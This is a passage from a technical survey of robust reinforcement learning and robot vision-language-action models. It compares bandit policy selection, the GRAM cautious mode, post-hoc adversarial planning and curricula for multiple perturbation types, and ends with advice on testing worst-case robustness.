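| Hopper | 3652 | 3616 | 2896 | 2579 |
| Walker | 6319 | 4178 | 5803 | 2722 |
| Half-cheetah | 7095 | 6289 | 4411 | 4269 |
| Ant | 5769 | 5596 | 4312 | 3164 |

(For the walker and the ant under attack, the paper's appendix gives 4239 and 4273 for the collection. Both figures match a competitor's best run to the last digit and look like copying errors.)

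Surprisingly, the collection wins even under the strongest attack, which is exactly the case the single policies trained for. Liu and colleagues suggest that those policies often got stuck in poor solutions. They cite as evidence that the best of 21 runs of a competing method did about as well as the collection's best run on the hopper and half-cheetah. Part of the collection's advantage may therefore come from having several attempts at training. Choosing among policies doesn't by itself explain the advantage, since the walker earned only 3158 under the strongest attack when the same bandit algorithm chose among the three competing policies.

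EXP3 can also follow a changing environment to some extent. When attacks on the ant switched on and off, with periods of 100 to 1,000 episodes, the weights changed with them and the average reward stayed above that of two single policies. DiAMetR, by contrast, assumes that the distribution shift stays fixed during selection.

Both selection rules favor the policy with the highest average return on the job, which can hurt worst-case performance even if every policy in the collection is robust. Suppose a tenth of the pegs on a job are too large for the near hole. With the payoffs used earlier, the policy that goes to the near box averages 36 and the one that goes to the far box earns 25. The bandit therefore learns to use the near box and fails with every large peg. Comparing policies by CVaR instead would fix this, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ only one trial in ten would count toward a policy's score,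 so selection would take even longer.

### One policy with a cautious mode

Bandit selection changes the policy only between episodes, which is too late for a robot that steps from a floor onto ice and has to react before it falls. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) combines adaptive and robust behavior in one network, so that a four-legged robot can become more cautious during a run.

The adaptive part resembles Yu and colleagues' identifier. In simulation, an encoder condenses the true context (friction, added mass, and the strength and angle error of each of twelve joints) into eight numbers, $z$, which the policy receives along with the state. The true context is unavailable on the real robot, so an adaptation network learns to estimate $z$ from the last 16 time steps, about a third of a second. Queeney and colleagues call this approach contextual RL. It works well within the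 training range, but the estimate may be meaningless outside that range.

GRAM therefore reserves one value, $z_{\text{rob}} = 0$, for robust behavior. Its adaptation network takes a random input along with the history, so it can produce several estimates of $z$ from the same history. Training pushes these estimates together on familiar histories, while on unfamiliar ones they tend to spread out. GRAM draws eight estimates, computes their mean $\hat\mu_t$ and total variance $v_t$, and gives the policy a blend:

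$$\hat z_t = (1 - w_t)\, z_{\text{rob}} + w_t\, \hat\mu_t, \qquad w_t = \exp\big(-\beta \max\{v_t - \delta,\, 0\}\big)$$

(The weight $w$ is $\alpha$ in the paper, where it is unrelated to the CVaR level.) Since $z_{\text{rob}}$ is zero, the blend shrinks the estimate toward zero as the variance rises.

The thresholds come from variances measured in familiar conditions after training. Queeney and colleagues set $\delta$ to the 90th percentile, below which the policy relies fully on the estimate. They choose $\beta$ so that the weight falls to 0.01 at the 99th percentile. If those percentiles were 2 and 4, $\beta$ would be $\ln(100)/2 \approx 2.3$, and a variance of 3 would reduce the weight to 0.1. The change is therefore abrupt. Because $\delta$ is the 90th percentile, one in ten familiar time steps also makes the policy at least slightly more cautious.

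Both kinds of behavior train together in many parallel simulations:

1. In some simulations, the policy receives the true $z$ and learns to adapt.
2. In the others, it receives $z = 0$ while an adversary shoves the robot 5% of the time. The adversary learns which direction does the most harm, and its shoves grow until they can change the robot's velocity by 1 meter per second.
3. The algorithm adds the two losses and updates the single policy.
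4. The simulations swap roles and the process repeats.

The swaps can put both modes in a single run, so training also covers changes between them. After 10,000 such updates, the adaptation network trains for another 5,000 without the adversary.

The robot trained on flat ground with at most 3 kg of added mass. Near conditions, just outside the training range, were a 6 kg load, a 5° slope, 5 cm bumps or a frozen back hip. Far conditions were a 9 kg load, a 10° slope, 10 cm bumps or a randomly chosen frozen joint. The table gives average returns on a scale from 0 to 1:

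| Method | Familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Robust RL (adversarial training only) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Contextual RL | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM without the blend | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GRAM without mixed runs | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Separate adaptive and robust policies | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

GRAM comes within 0.02 of the best of the other three standard methods in familiar and far conditions, and beats all three in near ones. But the blending formula contributes little to this. Joint training without the formula scores 0.55 in far conditions and slightly more than full GRAM in familiar and near ones. Most of the improvement over contextual RL therefore comes from training one network in both modes.

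The version with separate policies is closest to DiAMetR's approach, except that it switches during a run when the uncertainty crosses a threshold. In far conditions it scores 0.41, no better than contextual RL, although adversarial training alone reaches 0.59. Queeney and colleagues don't explain why. The switch may come too late, or the robust policy may take over while the robot is stumbling, in a posture that policy has never had to handle. Removing mixed runs lowers the score from 0.58 to 0.46, which supports the second explanation, because that version also lacks practice at changing modes.

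On the real robot, four moderate scenarios caused no failures for any method. GRAM walked the six-meter course in 8.17 seconds on average, compared with 8.71 for robust RL and 9.38 for contextual RL. In three harder scenarios, it was the only method that always reached the goal:

| Scenario | GRAM | Robust RL | Contextual RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
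| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The advantage over contextual RL is clear, but the advantage over robust RL could be due to chance. Even if robust RL were just as reliable, all three failures would fall on it about 11% of the time. Robust RL got stuck because of its wide, conservative gait, whereas contextual RL often failed just as the surface changed.

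Queeney and colleagues also trained every method on a wider range of loads, up to 9 kg, and tested them in simulation with a 9 kg load. Robust RL did better than contextual RL when trained on the narrow range. Contextual RL did better with the wide range, because training now included the 9 kg load and robust RL was needlessly cautious. GRAM performed about as well as the better method in each case. A designer who can't tell whether the training range is wide enough therefore risks a smaller loss of performance with GRAM.

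But GRAM relies on its robust mode only when the recent motion is unfamiliar, and the motion can be familiar even when the context is unknown. While the peg-inserting arm approaches the boxes, a large peg produces the same motion as a small one. If both sizes occurred in training, this motion is familiar, the eight estimates agree, and the policy stays in its adaptive mode even though it has no information about the peg. SIRSA's networks may have a similar problem. GRAM is better suited to conditions that change how the robot moves, and its robust mode can be only as good as the adversary it trained against.

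### Planning around a finished policy

Herremans and colleagues don't change training at all. They start with an agent that has learned in an unperturbed simulator by model-based policy optimization, a standard method that also trains several models to predict the next state and reward. The finished agent has a policy, these models and a value function $V$ that predicts future return. At every time step, their planner does the following:

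1. It samples sequences of future actions, starting from what the trained policy would do.
2. It simulates each sequence in the learned model. After every predicted movement, it shifts the predicted state, within a small radius, to where $V$ is lowest.
3. It cuts a simulation short if the learned models disagree by more than a threshold.
4. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the value of the final state.
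5. It samples new sequences around the best ones and repeats the process, seven times in all.
6. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan and starts again from the new state.

To find the harmful shift $\delta$ in the second step, the planner follows the slope of the value function downhill,

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\left(\delta - \eta\, \frac{\nabla V(s'+\delta)}{\|\nabla V(s'+\delta)\|}\right)$$

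where $s'$ is the predicted state, $\eta$ is a step size, and Proj pulls the shift back inside the radius if it has left it. One to three such steps were always enough. For a one-legged hopper, this means that every imagined hop lands slightly worse than the model predicts, so a plan that barely keeps its balance gets a low score.

The operator can change the radius between actions without any training. Herremans and colleagues tested the planner on two simulated robots, varying the torso mass and friction of a hopper and the damping and gear ratio of a two-jointed arm called Reacher. Performance fell more slowly with the planner than without it in every case, including when two parameters changed at once. On the hopper, planning without the harmful shifts often added no robustness, so the gain came from including them. On Reacher, planning helped considerably even without those shifts.

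In a sweep on the hopper with different torso masses, settings of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 all worked well, while performance declined at 0.12, so the operator doesn't have to find one exact value. The paper's formula squares the setting to get the radius, so the actual limit at a setting of 0.06 may be 0.0036. Planning further ahead also made the hopper more robust, up to about 70 steps, after which errors in the learned model accumulated too fast, and Herremans and colleagues chose 40 steps.

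The drawback is the computation required at every step. Looking 20 steps ahead for the hopper took 0.09 seconds on the two fastest graphics cards tested and 0.15 seconds on the slowest. Looking 40 steps ahead, the depth listed among the settings, would presumably take about twice as long. By comparison, GRAM's robot chooses 50 actions per second, which leaves 0.02 seconds for each. Reacher needs only five steps of lookahead and took between 0.014 and 0.024 seconds, so the method might run in real time on simple machines with a good graphics card.

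A planner can also exploit errors in its model. On Reacher, removing the disagreement check made the planner worse than the original policy. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) finds that planners using learned world models can settle on bad plans that the model cannot detect. It also cites an earlier case in which further planning reduced the true return while the predicted return stayed high. Checking for disagreement among several models helps, but it presumably misses errors that all of them share.

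The method has no guarantee of robustness beyond one step. A robust plan would shift each state to where the robust value, the best return still achievable if the adversary keeps interfering, is lowest. The finished agent has only an ordinary value function, which estimates the return if the interference stops. With one step of lookahead, the calculation matches one step of the standard robust recursion, but with more steps this no longer holds. The estimates become more pessimistic but do not necessarily approach the robust value. Herremans and colleagues argue that the two values are usually low in the same states, since a hopper that has fallen over earns nothing more in either case. That is plausible for falling, but less so for a state that is safe only if nothing else goes wrong, such as standing at the edge of a drop.

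### Comparing the methods

None of these papers tests its method against another in the table, so the table compares the methods' requirements, not their performance.

| | Trials before use | Knowledge needed | Computation while acting | If the first guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-conditioning (SIRSA) | None | A set for each job | A few small networks | Corrects what the policy can identify |
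| DiAMetR | 250 meta-episodes | How tasks can vary | One policy at a time | Changes policy over many episodes |
| GRAM | None | A training range and a suitable adversary | A few small networks | Becomes cautious within a run if motion looks unfamiliar |
| Post-hoc planning | None, apart from tuning | A radius | A full search at every step | Keeps the radius until the operator changes it |

The number of trials matters most when a failure causes serious damage or delay. DiAMetR's 500 episodes are reasonable for a robot that will handle thousands of pegs on the same job, if a jammed peg delays it by only a few seconds. They are unreasonable for a job of twenty pegs, or for a robot that breaks when it falls. Retraining may be the better choice if the operator can collect data safely. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a legged robot whose original policy failed every trial with a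 15 kg payload and every trial on oiled ground. The researchers used about half an hour of real data for each condition to update a learned simulator, then fine-tuned the policy in it. The new policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the oil.

Set-conditioning makes the best use of what an operator knows. An operator who has measured the pegs can give the policy that information, and the arm goes to the right box on its first attempt. DiAMetR would have to infer the same information from successes and failures, and GRAM has no input for it. The planner's radius is not much help either, because it limits how far a predicted state may move without distinguishing a larger peg from a stiffer joint. Tuning the radius in the nominal simulator gives only an upper limit on robustness, not the amount needed in the real environment.

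This advantage becomes a weakness when the operator's set is wrong. If the true peg is larger than any in the set, SIRSA sends the arm to the near box and would do the same with the next large peg, because it starts every episode from the operator's set. DiAMetR would eventually detect the low returns. An operator could combine the two methods by giving a set-conditioned policy several candidate descriptions, from narrow to wide, and letting a bandit algorithm choose among them. This would require training one policy instead of nine, and the operator could still rule out descriptions known to be wrong. The bandit would still need many trials, and it would have to score each description by its worst outcomes for the policy to remain robust to rare large pegs.

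## Training against different kinds of perturbation

The perturbation sets so far have differed mostly in center and width. Robots that work from camera images and written instructions also face perturbations that differ in kind, such as camera noise, motor errors and reworded instructions. There is no natural scale for comparing the size of these changes, such as tilting an image by 20 degrees and calling a plate a dish, so a designer can't cover both by widening one set. The designer has to list the kinds, choose a strength for each, and decide how to divide the training among them.

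### Rules for dividing the training

With $n$ kinds of perturbation, the main options are:

| Rule | What the policy trains on at each step | Perturbed copies per example |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | One kind, drawn at random | 1 |
| Averaging | All kinds, equally weighted | $n$ |
| Worst kind | Whichever kind causes the largest error | $n$ |
| Curriculum | Kinds and strengths in a planned order, from easy to hard | 1 |
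| Bandit | One kind, chosen for the harm it has done and how rarely it has come up | 1 |

Random mixing and averaging have the same objective in expectation, but averaging gives steadier updates and requires more computation. Always training against the worst kind of perturbation amounts to training on a single set, the union of all the sets.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared averaging with the worst-kind rule on image classifiers. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, an attacker could either add faint noise to every pixel or rotate and shift the image. When the attacker picked the more damaging kind for each image, averaging gave 65.2% accuracy and the worst-kind rule gave 65.7%. Averaged over the two kinds, accuracy was 73.0% with averaging and 72.4% with the worst-kind rule. Each rule did slightly better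 on its own objective, but with 1,000 test images, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The choice between the rules mattered little here, and both need more computation as the number of kinds grows.

### Populations of adversaries and early curricula

Pinto and colleagues trained a policy against a single learned opponent. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argue that a policy trained this way can adapt too narrowly to that opponent. Suppose a robot is learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south.

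They therefore train several adversaries and draw one at random for each run. Each adversary adds its own command to the robot's, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum, and learns only from the runs it took part in. If the robot starts to rely on the habits of one adversary, another can gain by pushing in a different direction. The table gives average rewards on eight combinations of friction that Vinitsky and colleagues held out from training:

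| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, though the difference was very small on the ant. On the hopper, robustness declined with more than three adversaries, perhaps because each one then gets less training. Policies trained against three adversaries also held up against adversaries from other training runs, while a policy trained against one did very badly. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) similarly evaluates agents against a large, varied population of adversaries, since an agent tested against only a few can look robust merely because they were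 badly tuned.

Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries all act through the robot's commands, so the population adds variety within only one kind of perturbation. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes a more general loop in which a scheduler draws adversaries uniformly, by priority, or by game-theoretic weights. The adversaries in that loop need not act through the same channel.

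In *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023) trained teams of simulated agents under two kinds of noise at once, chosen from noise in the observed state, the actions and the reward. Their curriculum raises the level of one kind by a step, trains until the agents succeed, skips any levels they can already handle, and then does the same for the other kind. It doesn't skip levels of reward noise, because rewards aren't used after training.

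### How RobustVLA picks a perturbation

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output commands for a robot. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tune such models on recorded demonstrations. This is imitation and not reinforcement learning, so the robot does not practice by trial and error, but their rule for choosing among perturbations would work in either setting. (A separate method with the same name, *RobustVLA* (2025), does use online reinforcement learning. It adds one penalty for sensitivity to observation noise and another to keep the policy stable under action noise.)

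Their main experiments use $\pi_0$, a publicly released model. It starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a short sequence of arm commands $A$. At each stage the network predicts a direction of change $v_\theta$, and training compares this with the direction $u$ defined by the demonstration. The harm done by a perturbation $\omega$ of the input $o$ is the increase in squared error on the same demonstration:

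$$r(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|v_\theta(A^\tau, \omega(o)) - u\|^2 - \|v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - u\|^2\,\right]$$

where $A^\tau$ is the partly formed command sequence. This gap gives blurred images and reworded instructions a common unit.

Training on whichever kind has the largest measured gap would risk neglecting kinds with outdated measurements. Guo and colleagues instead treat each kind as an option in a bandit problem and use the upper-confidence-bound rule, which selects the kind with the highest

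$$r(\omega) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N(\omega)}}$$

Here $n$ is the training step, and $\alpha$, unrelated to the CVaR level, is 1. The gaps are first rescaled by their running mean and spread. $N(\omega)$ is how often the rule has chosen kind $\omega$ within a sliding window of 100, so a kind that the model mastered long ago can come up again.

For example, suppose that after 100 steps with three kinds the figures are:

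| Kind | Rescaled harm | Times chosen | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 0.6 | 60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Image rotation | 0.3 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Reworded instruction | 0.3 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The next step trains on a reworded instruction, even though dead pixels do twice as much harm, because the estimate for reworded instructions is based on only ten tries. If the harms stay the same, training returns to dead pixels after four steps on reworded instructions.

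A weakness of this reward is that it measures harm and not what the model can learn. If one option blacked out the camera entirely, its gap would stay large forever and the bandit would keep choosing it, much as impossible contexts can fill the worst fraction under CVaR. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) instead rewards the overall improvement in robustness that a training step produces. That is closer to the real goal but harder to measure, because a step on one kind can raise or lower robustness to the others, and the algorithm does not see those effects immediately. (Guo and colleagues' pseudocode updates the bandit with the negative of the loss, which would favor the least harmful kinds. This contradicts their text and is presumably a misprint.)

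### Why motor errors get separate treatment

A noisy image doesn't change what the robot should do, so the demonstrated action is still correct. A motor error moves the arm off its intended path, possibly into a situation that no demonstration covers, and further errors follow. Guo and colleagues found that $\pi_0$'s success rate dropped to 52.4% with action noise of 2.5% of the allowed range, and to zero at 5%.

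They therefore leave action noise out of the bandit's options and train on it at every step. They add a small error $\delta$ to the demonstrated action, choosing the $\delta$ that increases the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.03} \|v_\theta(\hat{A}^\tau, o) - (u - \delta)\|^2$$

where $\hat{A}^\tau$ is the partly formed sequence with the error included. Three gradient steps find an approximate worst case. The total loss adds this term to the ordinary loss and the loss under the bandit's chosen perturbation, all with equal weight.

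This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its target actions. But unlike an agent that learns in a simulator, the model can't practice recovering from its mistakes, because the recordings don't change in response to its errors.

The method also assumes that the robot performs better when the loss is lower. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the worst-case loss and success under action noise. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the correlation appears to come from only four training settings.

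### What the bandit improved

Guo and colleagues tested 17 kinds of perturbation on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. Eleven affect the model's inputs: six camera faults, three changes to the instruction, distracting objects and altered lighting. The other six affect the robot's movement: five command errors and an external push. The table gives success rates in percent, with the input columns calculated from their individual results:

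| Training | Average of 17 | Worst of 17 | Average of 11 input kinds | Worst input kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6 | 20.8 | 73.2 | 20.8 |
| Random mixing of input kinds | 61.8 | 27.6 | 72.5 | 54.0 |
| Full method without input training | 64.8 | 36.3 | 72.6 | 40.8 |
| Full method without action noise | 71.7 | 31.9 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| Full method without the bandit | 69.3 | 35.9 | 79.3 | 62.3 |
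| Full method | 76.6 | 36.0 | 90.4 | 69.5 |

The bandit raises the average from 69.3% to 76.6% but leaves the worst result almost unchanged. The full method does worst on random (Gaussian) noise in the commands, which the bandit can't select. Among the eleven kinds of input perturbation, which it can select, the minimum rises from 62.3% to 69.5%. The largest gains are on shifted images (62.3% to 92.7%) and rotated images (70.7% to 94.4%). Raising the overall minimum would require a better way to train against motor errors, which a rule for choosing among camera and language perturbations can't provide.

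Random mixing did no better than the base model on average, but it did much better on some perturbations and much worse on others. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 54.5%, while success with instructions full of typos and chatter fell from 79.2% to 56.7%. Random mixing also lacks the full method's training on action noise, so the gap between the two overstates the bandit's effect. Comparing versions with and without the bandit is fairer, although the paper does not specify how the version without it chooses perturbations.

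BYOVLA, an earlier defense designed for visual input, finds image regions that distract the model and paints over them. It raised success by an average of 4.0 points across the six camera faults but did not improve it under perturbations outside vision. Among the camera faults, success rose by 22.3 points with dead pixels but fell by 7.5 points under color changes.

The full method also beat the base model by 14.5 points when an input perturbation and a movement perturbation occurred together. On a real robot arm, with 25 demonstrations per task, it beat the base model by 65.6 points. With 100 demonstrations of one task, the lead was 30 points, so part of the benefit with 25 demonstrations probably came from making up for scarce data.

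Which kind of perturbation is worst depends on how strong the test's designer made each one. If Guo and colleagues had set all command errors at the 5% level, the base model's worst result would have been zero. Most of the test perturbations also appeared in training, so an independent benchmark such as LIBERO-Plus is a stricter test.

### A 2026 curriculum

In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026; not the Xie behind SIRSA) train vision-language-action models first on corrupted instructions, then on corrupted images. The perturbations become more frequent and more severe within each part. A final stage uses only clean demonstrations to restore precision. They measure severity from 0 to 1 as the share of text corrupted, the share of the image covered, or the rotation as a fraction of its maximum. This scale puts the kinds of perturbation in order for training, but a severity of 0.5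 may not do equal harm in each.

The table gives success rates for OpenVLA, another public model:

| Training | Text, seen in training | Text, new | Images, seen in training | Images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Clean and perturbed data mixed | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Two stages, no curriculum | 62.6 | 51.9 | 46.1 | 64.4 |
| Curriculum, no clean stage | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
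| Full method | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

The curriculum adds 4 to 6 points within the two-stage scheme. But the full method gains only about 3 points over mixing everything on text, and almost nothing on images seen in training. It does no better than the untrained model on new image perturbations.

*STRONG-VLA* attributes the weakness of mixing to conflicting gradients, meaning that clean and perturbed data pull the network's weights in different directions. The measurements don't support this well. In the original model, the cosine similarity between the clean and text-perturbed gradients was 0.09, where −1 would mean direct opposition and 0 no relation, so the two objectives were nearly unrelated. Mixing raised the similarity to 0.50.

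Neither the curriculum nor RobustVLA is better in every case. On five shared perturbations with $\pi_0$, the curriculum's lowest success rate was 81.3% and RobustVLA's was 69.5%. With OpenVLA, RobustVLA did better, at 26.6% against 1.0%, because the curriculum-trained model almost always failed under strong image noise, where RobustVLA reached 60.9%. In the curriculum's own image-noise tests, presumably with milder noise, the curriculum-trained OpenVLA succeeded 65% of the time, so including image noise in training guarantees little unless its strength matches the noise in the test.

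### When robustness to one kind hurts another

Training against one kind of perturbation can improve or reduce robustness to another. Guo and colleagues' version trained with action noise but no input perturbations raised success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 40.8%, but lowered it by 11.4 points with shifted images, 9.2 with rotated images and 7.8 with color changes. Often the effect on other kinds is small. In *PerturBot* (2026), training against vision, language or action perturbations raised the score for that kind by 0.23 to 0.25 and the scores for the other two by at most 0.03.

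Reinforcement learning shows similar trade-offs. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a simulated four-legged robot trained with random action noise did better than one trained ordinarily against two adversaries, but worse under other perturbations. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Korkmaz that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalize.

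Tramèr and Boneh prove that some trade-offs are unavoidable. In their model, a classifier distinguishes two classes, +1 and −1, using one strong feature that usually equals the class and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. For class +1, their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time.

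An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.04 can move the average of the sum from 200 to −200, but can change the strong feature by only 0.04. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 across all features can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier can therefore resist the first attacker by using the strong feature, or the second by using the sum.

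The classifier cannot resist both attacks. If the spread-out attack reverses the weak features of an input from class +1, the strong feature still usually points to +1, but the weak ones lean toward −1. If the concentrated attack flips the strong feature of an input from class −1, the result looks exactly the same. Any answer the classifier gives is therefore wrong for one of the two classes. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, no better than random guessing.

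The effect is less extreme on real data. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the error rate of a single classifier trained against several kinds of perturbation was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of separate classifiers trained against one kind each.

The argument also applies to a policy whenever two perturbations make different situations look the same and those situations require different actions. But a policy receives a sequence of observations, so the situations have to stay indistinguishable over time. If a fault affects only some frames, a policy with memory can use the others. It can also act to get a better view, which a classifier can't do.

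A policy may also have to change its plan. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. Suppose the agent's battery might also be weak and could run out on the longer route. Preparing for fog and preparing for a weak battery then favor different bridges, even if the agent can easily tell the two problems apart after setting out.

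Robustness can also conflict with the task itself. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained a robot model to ignore colored lighting by randomly changing the colors, including the hue, in its training images. On one set of simulated tasks, an optimized spotlight reduced the ordinary model's success rate from 89.4% to zero, while the new model reached 93.2% under a spotlight optimized against it. But the new model did just as well on gray images, because it had learned to ignore color. When a real arm had to pick a red or a blue ball as instructed, the new model's success rate under normal lighting was 48.8%, compared with 78.8% for the ordinary model, and 90% of the new model's failures involved the wrong ball.

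Random hues can make a red ball look blue without changing the correct action, so the training set removed the color difference that the task depended on. Watanabe and colleagues then varied brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but not hue. Success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. With a second model, which often confused the colors even without this training, the differences in normal light were too small to be conclusive.

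Telling the policy which kind of perturbation to expect can remove some of these conflicts. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, a classifier given the type of attack would use the feature that withstands it. They also point out that rotating a CIFAR10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a classifier could detect the rotation and switch strategies. Switching between their two classifiers that were each trained on one kind of perturbation would give an average accuracy of about 77%. The network trained by averaging reached 73.0%, so it evidently did not learn to switch.

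RobustVLA and the 2026 curriculum don't give the model any such description. A set-conditioned policy could receive one strength per kind, with zero for kinds the operator has ruled out. For instance, an operator who has remounted a camera could allow for rotated images without making the robot prepare for motor faults. But the training sets would have to include combinations of kinds. When Tramèr and Boneh's attacker mixed weaker pixel noise with smaller rotations, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the classifier had trained on both kinds separately.

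## Testing whether a policy is robust to several sets

To test whether a policy is robust to several perturbation sets, the tester has to estimate its worst-case return on many sets, including some unlike those used in training. Much of the work happens before training, when the tester decides which sets to hold out and how to keep the comparison fair.

### Before training

The tester first divides the family of perturbation sets into training, validation and test groups. To test whether the policy generalizes to new sets, the tester has to withhold whole set descriptions from training, such as all those that are wide in peg size and narrow in step size. Withholding only individual contexts is not enough. Suppose the peg-inserting arm trains on a set of pegs from 14 to 18 (in thousandths of the simulator's units), and the test uses the same set with new peg sizes. The policy receives a familiar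 description, and the new sizes lie between familiar ones. A good score then shows that the policy generalizes to new contexts, which domain randomization can also achieve.

The test sets should vary in width, center and kind. For the arm, a set of almost zero width measures how much performance the policy loses by being robust when the operator already knows the context. The test sets, like the training sets, should be densest around the largest peg that fits the near hole. Each kind of perturbation needs testing at several strengths, since *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* warns that a perturbation budget suited to one environment or learning algorithm may not suit another. Sets fitted to one policy's sensitivities can reveal that policy's limits, but policies should be compared on the same sets.

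Every method should also get the same number of simulator steps and random seeds, and the same network size. The benchmark *RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) trained each of five algorithms for five million steps, with the same base architecture and ten seeds. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen from the one behind ROMBRL) trained each algorithm with its own procedure and prescribed budget. Its results show how each algorithm performs as published, but a difference in scores may come from the budgets.

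The tester should also fix the risk level $\alpha$ before testing. They can choose it on the validation sets, because choosing it on the test sets would inflate the scores.

### Looking for the worst context in each set

Xie and colleagues estimated the worst case by drawing 50 random contexts from each set and taking the lowest return. If a fraction $q$ of the set is bad, the chance that at least one of the 50 contexts is bad is

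$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

This gives a 92% chance of sampling at least one of the worst 5% of contexts, but only a 39% chance of sampling one of the worst 1%. Raising the chance for the worst 1% to 95% takes 299 contexts.

Failures that depend on several parameters are much easier to miss. Suppose a policy fails only when eight independent parameters are all in the worst fifth of their ranges. Those contexts make up $0.2^8$ of the set, or about 2.6 in a million, so the chance that the 50 contexts include at least one of them is about 0.01%. Finding one with 95% probability would take about 1.2 million contexts. In half-cheetah, where only three parameters matter at once, the chance with 50 contexts is still only 33%.

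An operator who cares only about how often the policy fails can ignore such rare contexts, but a worst-case guarantee must hold for every context in the set.

The sample minimum can also be too low. With only one run per context, a low return may be due to a hard context or to chance. If a policy is equally good in every context and its returns have a standard deviation of 10 between runs, the lowest of 50 runs will be about 22 below the average. Rerunning the worst few contexts with new random seeds helps show which are actually hard. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of contexts grows, so minimums from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

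Random sampling therefore needs to be combined with a search for the worst context. Zouitine and colleagues use a uniform grid, which is practical for their sets of one to three parameters. With ten values per parameter, a grid needs 1,000 environments for three parameters and 100 million for eight. Testing only the corners, where every parameter is at one end of its range, takes 256 environments for eight parameters. This is a quick first step, although the worst context may lie in the interior.

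*CMA-ES*, a standard search algorithm, can also search there. It draws a batch of contexts, shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution toward those with the lowest returns, and repeats. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses CMA-ES to find bad environments for training and checks the algorithm's choices against a version that uses a grid. A tester can do the same check on small sets before relying on the search for large ones. Each policy should get the same number of search steps. The lowest return found is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because a longer search might find a lower one.

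### Reporting every set

Suppose a policy scores 80 on 19 sets and 0 on the twentieth. Its average is 76, so it ranks above a policy that scores 75 on all twenty. If only the twentieth set has large pegs, the policy with the higher average is useless for jobs that involve them. A report should therefore list every set's score, or at least give the lowest beside the average, as the RobustVLA results did for kinds of perturbation. Averages within a set can also hide failures. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a non-robust algorithm whose average return was good under disturbed actions but whose worst-case return dropped drastically.

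When the result of each run is a success or a failure, the tester can also calculate how much a finite sample proves. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is valid for any number of runs. If all $N$ independent runs succeed, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability of failure is at most

$$1 - \delta^{1/N}$$

If a policy succeeds in all 50 test runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is 5.8% at 95% confidence, so it could still fail in one of every twenty contexts. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 runs with no failures, or 93 runs with one. GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if it misses the goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy can't appear safe by ending its runs early.

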